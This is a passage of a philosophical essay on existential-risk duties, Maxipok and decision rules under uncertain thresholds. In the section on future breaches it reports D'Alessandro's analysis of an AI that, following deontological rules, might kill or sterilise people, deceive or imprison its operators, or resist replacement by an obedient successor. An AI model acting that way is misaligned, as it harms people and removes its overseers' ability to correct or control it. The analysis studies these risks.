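It follows that people should try to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it to challenge the moral assumptions that lead to it.

They support step 4 with a case from Philippa Foot. A rescuer is driving to save five people from the tide and can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the rescuer must not do so. The ban on killing therefore has to outweigh the good of actively saving five lives as well as the harm of letting five people die. For step 5, they imagine a person with one vial of medicine who can use it to save one patient or let somebody else use it to save five. The person should obviously let the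 five be saved, even though this means giving up the chance to save someone personally.

To see how the steps combine, suppose that causing a death counts as −10, allowing one counts as −1, and both saving a life and allowing someone else to save one count as +1. Consider a remote effect that is equally likely to be a death or a rescue. If driving causes it, its expected score is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 1 = −4.5. If the person stays at home and allows it, the score is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0. With a thousand such effects, the drive scores −4,500, which the benefit of buying groceries cannot outweigh. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that even saving a child's life would not outweigh the expected harm, because the child's later actions and descendants would have so many unforeseeable effects.

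Lexical priority makes the problem worse for a threshold duty that doesn't allow offsetting. A drive to the supermarket has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in existential catastrophe. Staying at home cannot breach the duty if any catastrophe that follows from it counts as merely allowed. The agent must then stay at home, however much good the drive would do.

But staying still doesn't always count as allowing. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a case from Jonathan Bennett in which an earthquake throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay still, you seem to do more than let her die. On Bennett's account, you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Lying motionless rules out nearly all of them. Since the exact course of the future depends on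 your stillness, you seem to make that future happen just as you would by driving.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that an entire history can depend on someone's stillness even if no single event in it does. They also note that many philosophers reject Bennett's account. If a man lies daydreaming while dust settles on a circuit and sets off an explosion, he seems to let the victim die rather than kill him. MacAskill and Mogensen are not fully confident that their argument requires people to sit still, but if it doesn't, they suspect it requires something almost as bad, such as living without plans or intentions.

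A government is more like the person thrown down by the earthquake than the shopper deciding whether to go out. It already guards viruses, maintains dams and commands armies, so doing nothing is not obviously innocent. This weakens the case for inaction, but the government still has no safe option.

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future. The expected benefits of working to prevent an engineered pandemic, for example, fall in the same distant future as the unforeseeable harms and could be large enough to outweigh them. But this justifies only acts aimed at improving that future, which leaves hardly any room for anything else. A ban on doing harm would then demand almost as much as the total-risk duty.

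According to the forum post on the paralysis argument, this escape is ruled out by its own reasoning, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also increases the chance of a future with astronomical amounts of suffering. If the reasons against causing harm are strong enough to forbid a trip to the supermarket, they should also forbid taking that chance. The post adds that MacAskill and Mogensen never show that the asymmetry between harm and benefit is strong enough to condemn ordinary acts. A deontologist could hold that the good an act eventually causes is large enough to make up for the harm.

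### Acts that raise nobody's risk

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, gives a more direct answer. She argues that if behaviour does not increase anyone's prior risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it, other things being equal. Prior risk is the risk before anyone knows how things will turn out. A drive to the supermarket may lead to somebody's death in a hundred years, but it is just as likely to protect that person. These remote effects raise nobody's prior risk, so they give the driver no special reason to stay at home. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers this the correct response to the paralysis argument.

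In the numerical example, Unruh's principle makes causing a death count as −1, the same as allowing one. The expected score of a remote effect is then zero whether the person drives or stays at home, so the person can decide based on the groceries. The ordinary ban on harm still applies to an act that does raise somebody's risk, such as driving fast past a school.

MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case from Frances Kamm that challenges this principle. A community is considering an ambulance with brakes controlled by a computer. If someone is in the way but more patients on board would die if the ambulance stopped, the computer prevents it from stopping. Everyone in the community is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so buying the ambulance improves everyone's prospects. On Unruh's principle, the special constraint against doing harm would not apply to the purchase. MacAskill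 and Mogensen nevertheless think the community must not run the service, for the same reason that Foot's rescuer must not run over the person on the path.

Unruh's principle concerns the risks that individual people face. An impersonal duty to protect humanity's prospects is owed to nobody, so a version of the principle for that duty would have to use the probability of catastrophe instead. An act that did not raise this probability would face no special constraint. For example, going shopping would be unconstrained if it was as likely to avert a distant catastrophe as to cause one.

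The impersonal version handles an analogue of the ambulance case more easily. Suppose an automated asteroid defence prevents some collisions but has a smaller chance of steering an asteroid into the Earth by mistake. Unlike the ambulance, which kills a pedestrian so that its passengers can live, the defence makes everyone safer without sacrificing one group for another. If the duty protects humanity's prospects as a whole, it seems reasonable to offset the risk the defence creates against the larger risk it removes.

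But the justification for offsetting has to change. MacAskill and Mogensen, considering a related defence of ordinary acts, suggest that an act might be justifiable to each person if it makes nobody worse off in expectation. An impersonal duty cannot rely on this reasoning, because it does not require agents to justify themselves to anybody. The more natural justification is that only humanity's overall chance of catastrophe matters. If that is true, it is hard to see why an agent should merely avoid raising that chance when they could lower it. So the argument that allows the agent to act also supports premise 5.

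Under Unruh's principle, causing harm through some acts is no worse than allowing it, but the principle does not specify how bad allowing it is. If allowing a catastrophe has only ordinary weight, someone may go shopping instead of searching for asteroids. If it has the same lexical priority as causing one, they must search whenever that would lower the risk. An impersonal version of the principle would also leave the airport in the earlier example forbidden, because the airport raises the risk slightly. Unruh's reply therefore carries over as an answer to paralysis caused by evenly balanced, unforeseeable effects, but it does not show that an impersonal duty with lexical priority is modest.

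### Acting now against one's own future breaches

D'Alessandro examines what an advanced AI might do if its designers gave it deontological principles. One of his examples is anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar defends this view partly by arguing that each new life contains serious harms. If its duties were agent-relative, an AI that accepted anti-natalism would have no duty to stop other people from having children.

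But the AI might expect people to use it to help settle the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds, and it would regard its participation as a terrible wrong. If it aimed to minimise the number of wrongs it would ever commit, it might kill or disable about 10¹⁰ people now to avoid a high probability of helping to bring 10²³ or even 10³⁸ beings into existence later. D'Alessandro notes that some moral philosophers, including Heuer, Otsuka and Côté, defend the underlying principle that a person should violate fewer rights now when this is necessary to avoid personally violating a larger number of equally stringent rights later.

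Under an alternative rule, the AI would have to minimise its future wrongs without committing any wrong in the process. This would rule out killing people if the AI considered killing them wrong. D'Alessandro thinks the rule might still permit drastic measures, because the AI could conceivably judge it permissible to sterilise everyone nonlethally when the alternative was so much worse.

He doubts that agent-relativity alone removes the danger. Deontologists often state a constraint as a duty on each agent to ensure that they do not kill innocent people, and this can also cover the agent's future acts. Agent-relativity then stops the AI from policing other people's conduct but not from taking precautions against its own. If the duty covered only the agent's present act, the AI could not justify killing someone today on the grounds that this would prevent it from committing other wrongs later.

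It may also be unclear whose future acts count as the AI's own. D'Alessandro suggests that a system might regard a slightly modified successor as its future self, as people would regard whoever woke up after their brain surgery as themselves. If operators planned to replace a disobedient system with an obedient version, the disobedient system might therefore try to stop them. Governments face a similar difficulty, since a policy that keeps the present government from causing a catastrophe may pass the danger to the next government.

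The threshold duty would not normally lead an AI to exterminate humanity, because that would be the catastrophe it had to avoid. But if the duty had lexical priority and covered the AI's whole future, the AI might deceive or imprison its operators to remove a tiny chance that they would use it to build a weapon. D'Alessandro observes that most people who found that their favourite moral theory allowed existentially risky acts would take this as strong evidence against it. He doubts that we can rely on an AI to do the same.

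Burning the virus samples also involves taking a risk now to prevent a worse breach later, but it seems far more acceptable than D'Alessandro's extermination. The impersonal version of Unruh's test can explain why, since burning the samples lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.8%, whereas exterminating humanity makes a catastrophe certain. A strict ban on creating any risk now would forbid both acts, so the government would have to keep guarding the samples even though destroying them would be safer.

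### How much prevention the duty requires

People who limit the duty to their own acts can still care about preventing catastrophes. D'Alessandro cites Chappell's argument that it is odd to believe killing innocent people is seriously wrong while denying that it would be better if fewer people did it. Someone who thinks causing human extinction would be terrible should likewise want others not to cause it. But a reason to prevent something need not be as demanding as a duty not to do it.

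Lazar explains the difference with three runaway trolley cases. You may divert a trolley away from ten people even if it then kills two. If you can stop only one of two trolleys, you may save your son instead of ten strangers. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley towards two people. Saving ten people is therefore important enough to justify killing two, yet you do not have to give up your son to save ten, even though you have to give him up to avoid killing two.

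Ignorance also affects the two duties differently. Someone in the world will die in the next five minutes whom you could save by phoning to warn them. Lazar thinks you have no duty to make the call, because you cannot know whom to ring. But he thinks that if you accidentally kill someone, you have breached a duty to them even if you could not have known that your act was dangerous, though you may be fully excused. On this view, a government that accidentally starts a pandemic has breached its duty, while one that fails to stop an asteroid nobody could have detected has not. Premise 5 removes this difference by putting both cases under a single duty.

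Lazar proposes a rule that allows for such differences. People may always choose the act with the best expected moral result, but they may also choose a worse one if every better act would place an unreasonable extra burden on them. A better act is also optional if it is better only because it benefits the person acting. The expected results include agent-relative reasons, so a government can give extra weight to catastrophes it would itself cause. Under this rule, the government might not have to launch the raid abroad, even though the raid would lower the total risk. The raid might be wrong because of the risk it creates, or permissible but too burdensome to be required.

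Someone who gives prevention lexical priority cannot accept this limit, because no sacrifice would then be unreasonable. They could instead give lexical priority only to avoiding catastrophes the agent would cause, and give prevention ordinary weight. The government would then not have to launch the raid. But it could not burn its own samples if the duty forbade every new risk, and it could not build the airport even if the duty allowed offsetting.

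## Maxipok: maximising the chance of an acceptable future

Someone who accepts no duty to protect humanity's prospects can still arrive at almost the same rule. If they want to do as much good as possible, they may decide that nothing else they could influence matters as much as whether humanity has a future, because that future is so valuable. Nick Bostrom reasoned this way and called the resulting rule Maxipok.

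### Bostrom's rule and his caveats

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, first stated the rule as "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any future without an existential disaster. He argued that such a disaster would be so bad that reducing the risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. He thought it misguided to put the overall probability of disaster below 25%, but held that even 1% would deserve serious attention.

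Bostrom called Maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning a rule under which anything good enough is acceptable. This is true of outcomes, since a mediocre future counts for as much as a magnificent one if both avoid disaster, but Maxipok still requires the highest available probability of an okay outcome. A 99.5% chance is not good enough if a 99.55% chance is available. Maximising that probability is the same as minimising the probability of catastrophe, so a government that followed Maxipok to the letter would choose policy D, total surveillance, just as it would if the duty had lexical priority.

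Bostrom described maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral objectives than preventing a terminal disaster. He meant it to help people set priorities. Altruists tend to drift towards projects that make them feel good, and work on existential risk offers little of that feeling because these risks don't yet cause anyone to suffer. Several of the measures he proposed were fairly cheap, such as more money for asteroid surveys and a public watchdog to review hazardous physics experiments. He also saw a strong initial case for surveillance technology, though he wanted citizens to be able to watch the agencies that watched them.

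One of Bostrom's examples would require much greater sacrifices. Suppose a country refuses to join an agreement to control microscopic self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom argued that if persuasion failed, other countries should be ready to use force, because preventing humanity's destruction would override national sovereignty. But he added that the intervention should go no further than needed to reduce the threat "to an acceptable level". Under a strict minimisation rule, no level of risk is acceptable if a lower one is possible.

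Bostrom also contrasted Maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can eliminate existential risk. For example, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach the Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever we do, and maximin favours the option that would be most enjoyable if extinction were about to happen. This seemingly very cautious rule ignores probabilities. Among the four policies, it would favour A if people could enjoy A's benefits before the catastrophe, even though A carries the highest risk.

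Bostrom restated Maxipok in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and again called it a rule of thumb. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) formulate it as a rule that applies "when pursuing the impartial good". Unlike a duty with lexical priority, it therefore leaves open how much of their lives people must devote to the impartial good, and what they owe to their children or to people they have made promises to.

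### Ten million years for one percentage point

The calculation behind the rule comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, it could support 10²³ people. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean losing more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

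Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to support the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose a surviving civilisation would produce the same amount of value every year for T years. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the total. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point gains about 1% of the total, so the loss equals the gain when d is about 0.01 × T. If T is a billion years, the break-even delay is about 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

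Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", and that they could simplify their goal of maximising expected utility to "Minimize existential risk!" He thus derived the minimisation rule without lexical priority. His derivation assumes that the value of lives adds up across people and that future lives do not count for much less than present ones, although he thought somewhat weaker assumptions would also be enough.

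The conclusion is weaker for people who care only about those who exist now or will come to exist. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and Bostrom estimated the loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive. He considered this comparable to world poverty or disease, so reducing the risk would be very important without dominating everything else. If people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, they have far more to lose, but speed also matters because anyone who dies of old age first misses those benefits. Someone who holds this view would have to balance that danger against the risk of extinction.

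### How the value of survival drives the choice

The four policies show how expected value can lead to minimising risk. Let survival be worth K units plus the policy's other benefits, and let catastrophe be worth 0. A policy with probability p of catastrophe and b units of other benefits has expected value (1 − p) × (K + b). The table includes the fifth policy that the government's advisers might discover.

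| Policy | Expected value | Best when K is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 × (K + 100) | below 395 |
| B | 0.99 × (K + 95) | between 395 and 6,870 |
| C | 0.995 × (K + 60) | between 6,870 and 99,490 |
| D | 0.9955 × (K + 10) | between 99,490 and 995,500 |
| Fifth policy | 0.99551 × K | above 995,500 |

B overtakes A at the value of K where 0.98 × (K + 100) equals 0.99 × (K + 95). This gives 0.01 × K = 3.95, so K is 395. The same calculation gives the other values.

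K works much like Huemer's finite weight W, which would move the choice from A to B at 500, to C at 7,000 and to D at 100,000. The choice changes at slightly lower values of K because catastrophe now also destroys the policy's other benefits. Unlike W, which measures how seriously we take a duty, K measures how good the future would be, and estimates of its value can be enormous. Suppose policy A's 100 units represent good lives for ten billion people, so that one unit represents 100 million good lives. Bostrom's 10²³ people are then worth 10¹⁵ units, and the government should give up 10 units of other benefits for any reduction in risk greater than about one in 100 trillion.

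Nobody could measure a reduction that small, so in practice the government would have to do almost everything that lexical priority would require. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has such astronomical value.

### Better and worse ways of surviving

These calculations assume that K is the same under every policy, so total surveillance (policy D) loses 50 units compared with policy C but doesn't make the long-term future any worse. When K is very large, C is worth about 0.995 × K and D about 0.9955 × K. If total surveillance permanently lowered the value of a surviving future by slightly more than 0.05%, D's advantage would disappear. Raising K wouldn't restore it, because the loss would grow in proportion to the gain.

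MacAskill and Assadi make this the basis of their objection to Maxipok. They compare each action with a baseline in which the agent wastes the time or money. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline, and let K now be the total expected value of the future if no catastrophe happens. Let P′ and K′ be the same quantities under the action. If catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

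(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

To show that the two can conflict, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. Governments could form a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

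Suppose that without the world government, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving in a future worth 100, which gives an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99. With the world government, humanity is certain to survive in a future worth 95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so forming the government lowers expected value by 4. Maxipok nevertheless favours it. The threshold duty also requires it on the minimisation rule, because a 5% loss leaves humanity far above any plausible line and the government reduces the risk of crossing that line. Forming the government would raise expected value only if it removed a risk greater than 5%.

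MacAskill and Assadi dispute a precise, general version of Maxipok, which concerns the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. It holds that any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This version is false if some of the best actions work mainly by improving the future that follows survival. MacAskill and Assadi don't claim that reducing existential risk usually conflicts with improving the future.

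### Whether surviving futures are nearly equal in value

The precise version would be true if trajectory impact were always tiny. The assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy could guarantee this. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and nothing we do can move the future outside them. MacAskill and Assadi add that we must be able to change the probability of landing in the low-value cluster, and that differences within a cluster must be very small compared with the gap between the two. If all this holds, the only important thing an agent can do is move probability from one cluster to the other.

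The idea is attributed to Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide "relatively sharply" into very good and very bad ones. He granted that it would be less useful if futures varied continuously. Bostrom also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. If a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value almost always went on to achieve 90%, humanity's starting point above the threshold would make little difference.

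MacAskill and Assadi reply that even a civilisation that survives and prospers may not converge on what is good. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A defender could answer that very rich people eventually run out of things to want for themselves, and would spend the rest of their resources on doing good even if they cared about it only slightly, but some selfish desires never run out, such as the desire to own as many stars as possible. People can also be wrong about what is good, and might spend the resources of whole galaxies on temples to a god who doesn't exist.

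Another defence of Dichotomy holds that value has an upper limit. On a bounded version of total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome always increases with total well-being but never exceeds some maximum. Once total well-being is large, adding more hardly increases value. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives in peace and freedom. Intuitively, this has a large share of the value of the best possible future. Few people would exchange it for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better.

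Such a limit can reverse the verdict in the world-government case. Suppose f is the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that rises from 0 and levels off towards 1, and a surviving humanity would have a total well-being of 3. The future is then worth 0.995. If the world government reduces total well-being by 5%, to 2.85, the future is still worth 0.993. Without the government, a 1% risk of extinction makes the expected value 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.985, so forming the government is now better. When nearly all surviving futures are close to the maximum value, expected value is roughly that maximum multiplied by the probability of survival. An agent who wants to maximise expected value should therefore minimise the risk of extinction in most cases.

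This depends on where the curve flattens. If a surviving humanity would have a total well-being of only 0.3 on the same scale, a 5% reduction would lower value by 0.014, while removing the risk would add only 0.003, and the government would again be a mistake. The limit therefore has to be low enough that most futures in which humanity survives come close to it. But MacAskill and Assadi note that it also has to be high enough that the world is not already close to it, or humanity's survival would add little.

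A limit on value raises a further problem if the total includes everyone in the universe. The value of our actions then depends on how well ancient societies and distant aliens fare, which seems absurd. And if there are very many aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so the agent should act much as if value had no limit, though with more concern about losses than gains.

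Misery causes even more trouble for the bounded view. MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that badness has a limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, bad futures can vary enormously in value, and making a terrible future less terrible may matter more than preventing extinction. The expected value of humanity's survival could even be negative. They estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If filling one of them with happy people already brings value close to its maximum, while filling all of them with suffering is about 10²² times as bad, then a chance of such suffering above one in 10²² outweighs everything good about surviving. Someone who accepted this view might then have reason to promote extinction.

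The last defence of Dichotomy that MacAskill and Assadi consider places no limit on value. It says that the best use of resources, which they call "valorium", produces at least a thousand times as much value per unit as the average of the other likely uses that have some positive value. A civilisation that produced valorium would be so good that almost any other would be nearly worthless in comparison. Their evidence comes mainly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

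Other evidence suggests the differences are smaller. Perceived brightness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. People also seem to prefer a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. This suggests they do not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than those moments. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, since human preferences may reveal little about what very different minds could experience.

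They reject Dichotomy mainly because different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose humanity's survival is almost certain and groups that produce valorium will control 30% of all resources, so that the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. Increasing their share to 31% adds 1% of the best possible value, while increasing the probability of survival by one percentage point adds only 0.3%. Increasing that share would be an important opportunity if a few large groups divided space between them and we could influence which ones did well. With thousands of independent groups, the differences between them might average out, and nobody could easily change the total value.

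Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If futures fall into two clusters on one theory and are spread evenly on another, someone unsure which theory is right should expect some futures in between. A defender could reply that the best futures would be far more valuable if Dichotomy were true, so the two-cluster theory should dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi answer that, by the same reasoning, ever more extreme theories about the value of the best future would dominate in turn, even as they became less probable, until the expected value was no longer finite.

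### Whether anything short of catastrophe lasts

Maxipok could survive the failure of Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. The damage done by wars, dictatorships and bad institutions might fade over millions of years, and so might a loss like the world government's 5%. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would instead support maximising the probability that a civilisation descended from humanity survives. If even a global dictatorship eventually fades, preventing one does not have the permanent importance that Maxipok gives it.

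They also think that lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. Artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly and check the copies against stored versions. The first division of space could also be permanent if distance makes star systems much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill and Assadi present these mechanisms as plausible, and they base their comparison with extinction on judgement rather than a model. If the comparison is roughly correct, governments could improve the long-term future by adding reauthorisation clauses to major treaties or by temporarily banning claims to resources in space. In *Against Maxipok*, their summary for the research organisation Forethought, they add that none of this makes reducing existential risk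 less valuable in absolute terms.

When MacAskill and Assadi posted the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one commenter objected that they had treated a heuristic as a normative claim. The commenter argued that a heuristic cannot be true or false, so we should judge Maxipok by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically use. On this view, cases where Maxipok fails do not show that people would do better by trying to influence lock-in directly, which may be much harder to get right. The commenter also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that predictably harm the future would destroy more than 90% of its value and therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves.

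This is a fair defence of the rule Bostrom proposed in 2002, though it fits his slogans for utilitarians in *Astronomical Waste* less well. It also makes Maxipok much less demanding than the minimisation rule. People who use a heuristic have to watch for cases where the reasons behind it no longer apply. Maxipok works when a policy substantially changes the probability of catastrophe but has little effect on the value of surviving. Policy D would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk by putting everyone under total surveillance, which could easily make a surviving future worse, so it needs a separate calculation.

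### Risk aversion and futures worse than extinction

Bostrom's argument for minimising risk relies on expected value, which treats a 1% chance of 100 units as equal to one unit for certain. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that risk aversion can favour hastening extinction, though it might be expected to strengthen the case for preventing it.

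He imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction and improve the future, while the Quiet End Foundation tries to end humanity peacefully and painlessly. The donor can also leave things as they are, in which case four futures are possible. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life for one person.

| Future | Probability | Value |
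|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

The long futures last a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time. A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. A donation to the Happy Future Fund therefore makes both the long happy future and the long miserable one slightly more likely. The happy one is 100 times as probable, so the donation still raises expected value by about a billion units. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

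Pettigrew denies that morality requires us to maximise expected value. Many people would take 30 units of some good for certain over a 50% chance of 100, and he thinks this can be reasonable even if each extra unit is equally valuable to them. A simple risk-averse rule squares the probability of getting at least a given amount. The 50% chance then counts as 25%, so the gamble is worth 25 units, less than the certain 30.

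Applied to the four futures, squaring reduces the weight of the long happy future from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, so that future contributes only about a billion units. The weight of the long miserable future roughly doubles, so it subtracts about two trillion, far more than the other futures add. On this rule, extinction is better than the gamble humanity now faces, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation improves the score by about 18 million units. If the long miserable future were 100 times less likely, the same rule would favour the Happy Future Fund. The result depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can make with much confidence.

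It also matters whether a donor's attitude to risk affects what is morally right. Pettigrew offers two reasons to think it does. Morality might require people to take the same attitude to risk in moral choices as in choices about their own lives, with moral value replacing their own interests. Or it might require everyone to use an attitude that reflects those of the people affected, perhaps with extra weight for the risk-averse. In the version later published in *The Monist*, Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. Yet in 2022 he did not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He expected many readers to reject the theory of value or the consequentialism behind the calculation instead, and he remained agnostic about which response was correct.

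Maxipok would still favour the Happy Future Fund, provided that mediocre futures count as okay outcomes, because the donation makes an okay outcome more likely. But it does so by treating extinction and a billion years of misery as equally bad, since both are existential catastrophes. Suppose a policy lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raised the probability of permanent, universal misery by 0.09 percentage points. The total risk of existential catastrophe would fall by 0.01 percentage points, so a government that strictly followed Maxipok would have to adopt the policy.

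## When the location of the threshold is uncertain

So far the government has been unsure what its policies will lead to, but it has known which outcomes count as catastrophes. Premise 2 requires a line between those outcomes and all others, and nobody has said exactly where it lies. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Toby Ord as saying of his definition, "I leave the thresholds vague". Greaves suggests two settings for her formula, a loss of 90% or of 50%. These put the threshold at 10 or 50 on the scale from immediate extinction (0) to humanity's present prospects (100). A permanent dictatorship worth 30 would be a catastrophe if the threshold were 50, but not if it were 10.

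There may be a correct threshold that we don't know, in which case an agent can assign probabilities to where it lies. Alternatively, "catastrophe" may be like "bald", with clear cases on both sides and no exact boundary between them.

### Assigning probabilities to the threshold

Let X be the outcome of an option and T the threshold, measured on the same scale. Assume that they are independent, so that learning how things turned out would tell the agent nothing about where the threshold lies. Let F(x) be the probability that T is at or below x. An outcome of x then has a probability F(x) of reaching the threshold. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives

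P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × F(x) = E[F(X)].

The right-hand side is an expected utility, with F as the utility function. An agent who cares only about not falling short should therefore choose as if F(x) measured how good each outcome is.

Suppose one option gives 45 for certain and another gives 39 or 100 with equal probability. The table shows each option's probability of reaching the threshold, given three beliefs about where it lies.

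| Belief about the threshold | 45 for certain | 39 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 | **1** | 0.5 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50 | **0.75** | 0.725 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 0.45 | **0.695** |

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain outcome of 45 and a gamble with equal chances of 39 and 100. If the agent knows that the threshold is 40, the gamble is reckless, because half the time it falls just short. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the probability F(x) that an outcome of x is enough is x/100. The certain 45 then has a 45% chance of being enough, while the gamble has a chance of ½ × 0.39 + ½ × 1 = 0.695, or 69.5%. With this belief, minimising the chance of a shortfall is the same as maximising the expected outcome.

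Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, reached the same equation from the other direction, starting with someone who maximises expected utility and whose utility function is continuous, bounded and never decreasing. Such a function can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it then has every property of a probability distribution for a threshold. In one of their interpretations, the person wants to minimise the probability of ruin but does not know exactly what counts as ruin. They admitted that none of their interpretations completely convinced them.

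In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extend the result to Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, in which the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. They credit Karl Borch with a closely related approach in 1968. They conclude that nobody could tell from a person's choices whether they were maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

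### How far the duty then extends

Under a threshold duty, it isn't supposed to matter how far above the threshold an outcome is. But when the threshold is uncertain, raising an outcome from x to y is worth F(y) − F(x), the probability that the threshold lies between them. Improvements therefore count wherever the threshold might still be higher. If the threshold is known to lie between 30 and 50, an improvement from 60 to 70 is worth nothing. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the same improvement is worth 0.1.

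This could change the verdict on MacAskill and Assadi's world government, which removes a 1% risk of extinction but reduces the value of the future from 100 to 95. The duty now forbids creating this government if there is more than a 1% chance that the threshold lies between 95 and 100. But few people would say that a 5% loss ruins humanity's prospects. Someone who is unsure only whether the threshold is nearer 10 or 50 still has to support the world government.

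Uncertainty matters even less under Dichotomy, the assumption that futures fall into a nearly worthless cluster and a very valuable one. If we are certain that the threshold lies in the gap between the clusters, its exact position makes no difference.

Lexical priority makes even slight doubts about the threshold important. Suppose the government is 99.9% sure that the threshold lies between 10 and 50, and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly between 50 and 100. Raising the value of the long-term future from 80 to 81 then reduces the probability of a shortfall by 2 in 100,000. If avoiding a shortfall takes priority over everything else, no amount of present prosperity or liberty could justify forgoing that reduction. A government that instead gave the duty a finite weight of 10,000 units would give up at most 0.2 units for it. Uncertainty about the threshold replaces the sharp line in premise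 2 with a gradual curve, but it does not weaken premise 1. It makes the duty more demanding, because the government must now improve futures that are almost certainly good enough already.

### Attitudes to risk

The agent's beliefs about the threshold also determine which gambles the duty favours. If the agent thinks low thresholds are more likely than high ones, each further gain matters less than the one before, so the agent avoids risk. Castagnoli and Li Calzi jokingly describe such an agent as a believer in Murphy's Law, since the worst outcomes are the most likely values of the threshold.

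The pattern is different if the threshold is probably near some middle value. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the threshold follow a bell curve centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 10. A certain outcome of 50 has an 84% chance of meeting the threshold, while an equal chance of 40 or 60 has a 74% chance, so the agent chooses the certain outcome. But a certain outcome of 30 has only a 16% chance, while an equal chance of 20 or 40 has a 26% chance, so the agent gambles. LiCalzi (1999), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, uses this pattern to explain why people often take risks to avoid losses but not to make gains.

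*Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* discusses Hun Chung's theory of distributive justice, which builds the same S-shaped curve around each person's sufficiency threshold. Applied to humanity's prospects, the curve has the uncomfortable consequence that if those prospects already look likely to fall short of the threshold, a duty to avoid ruin can favour gambles that would probably make them worse, provided the gambles offer some chance of a good enough future.

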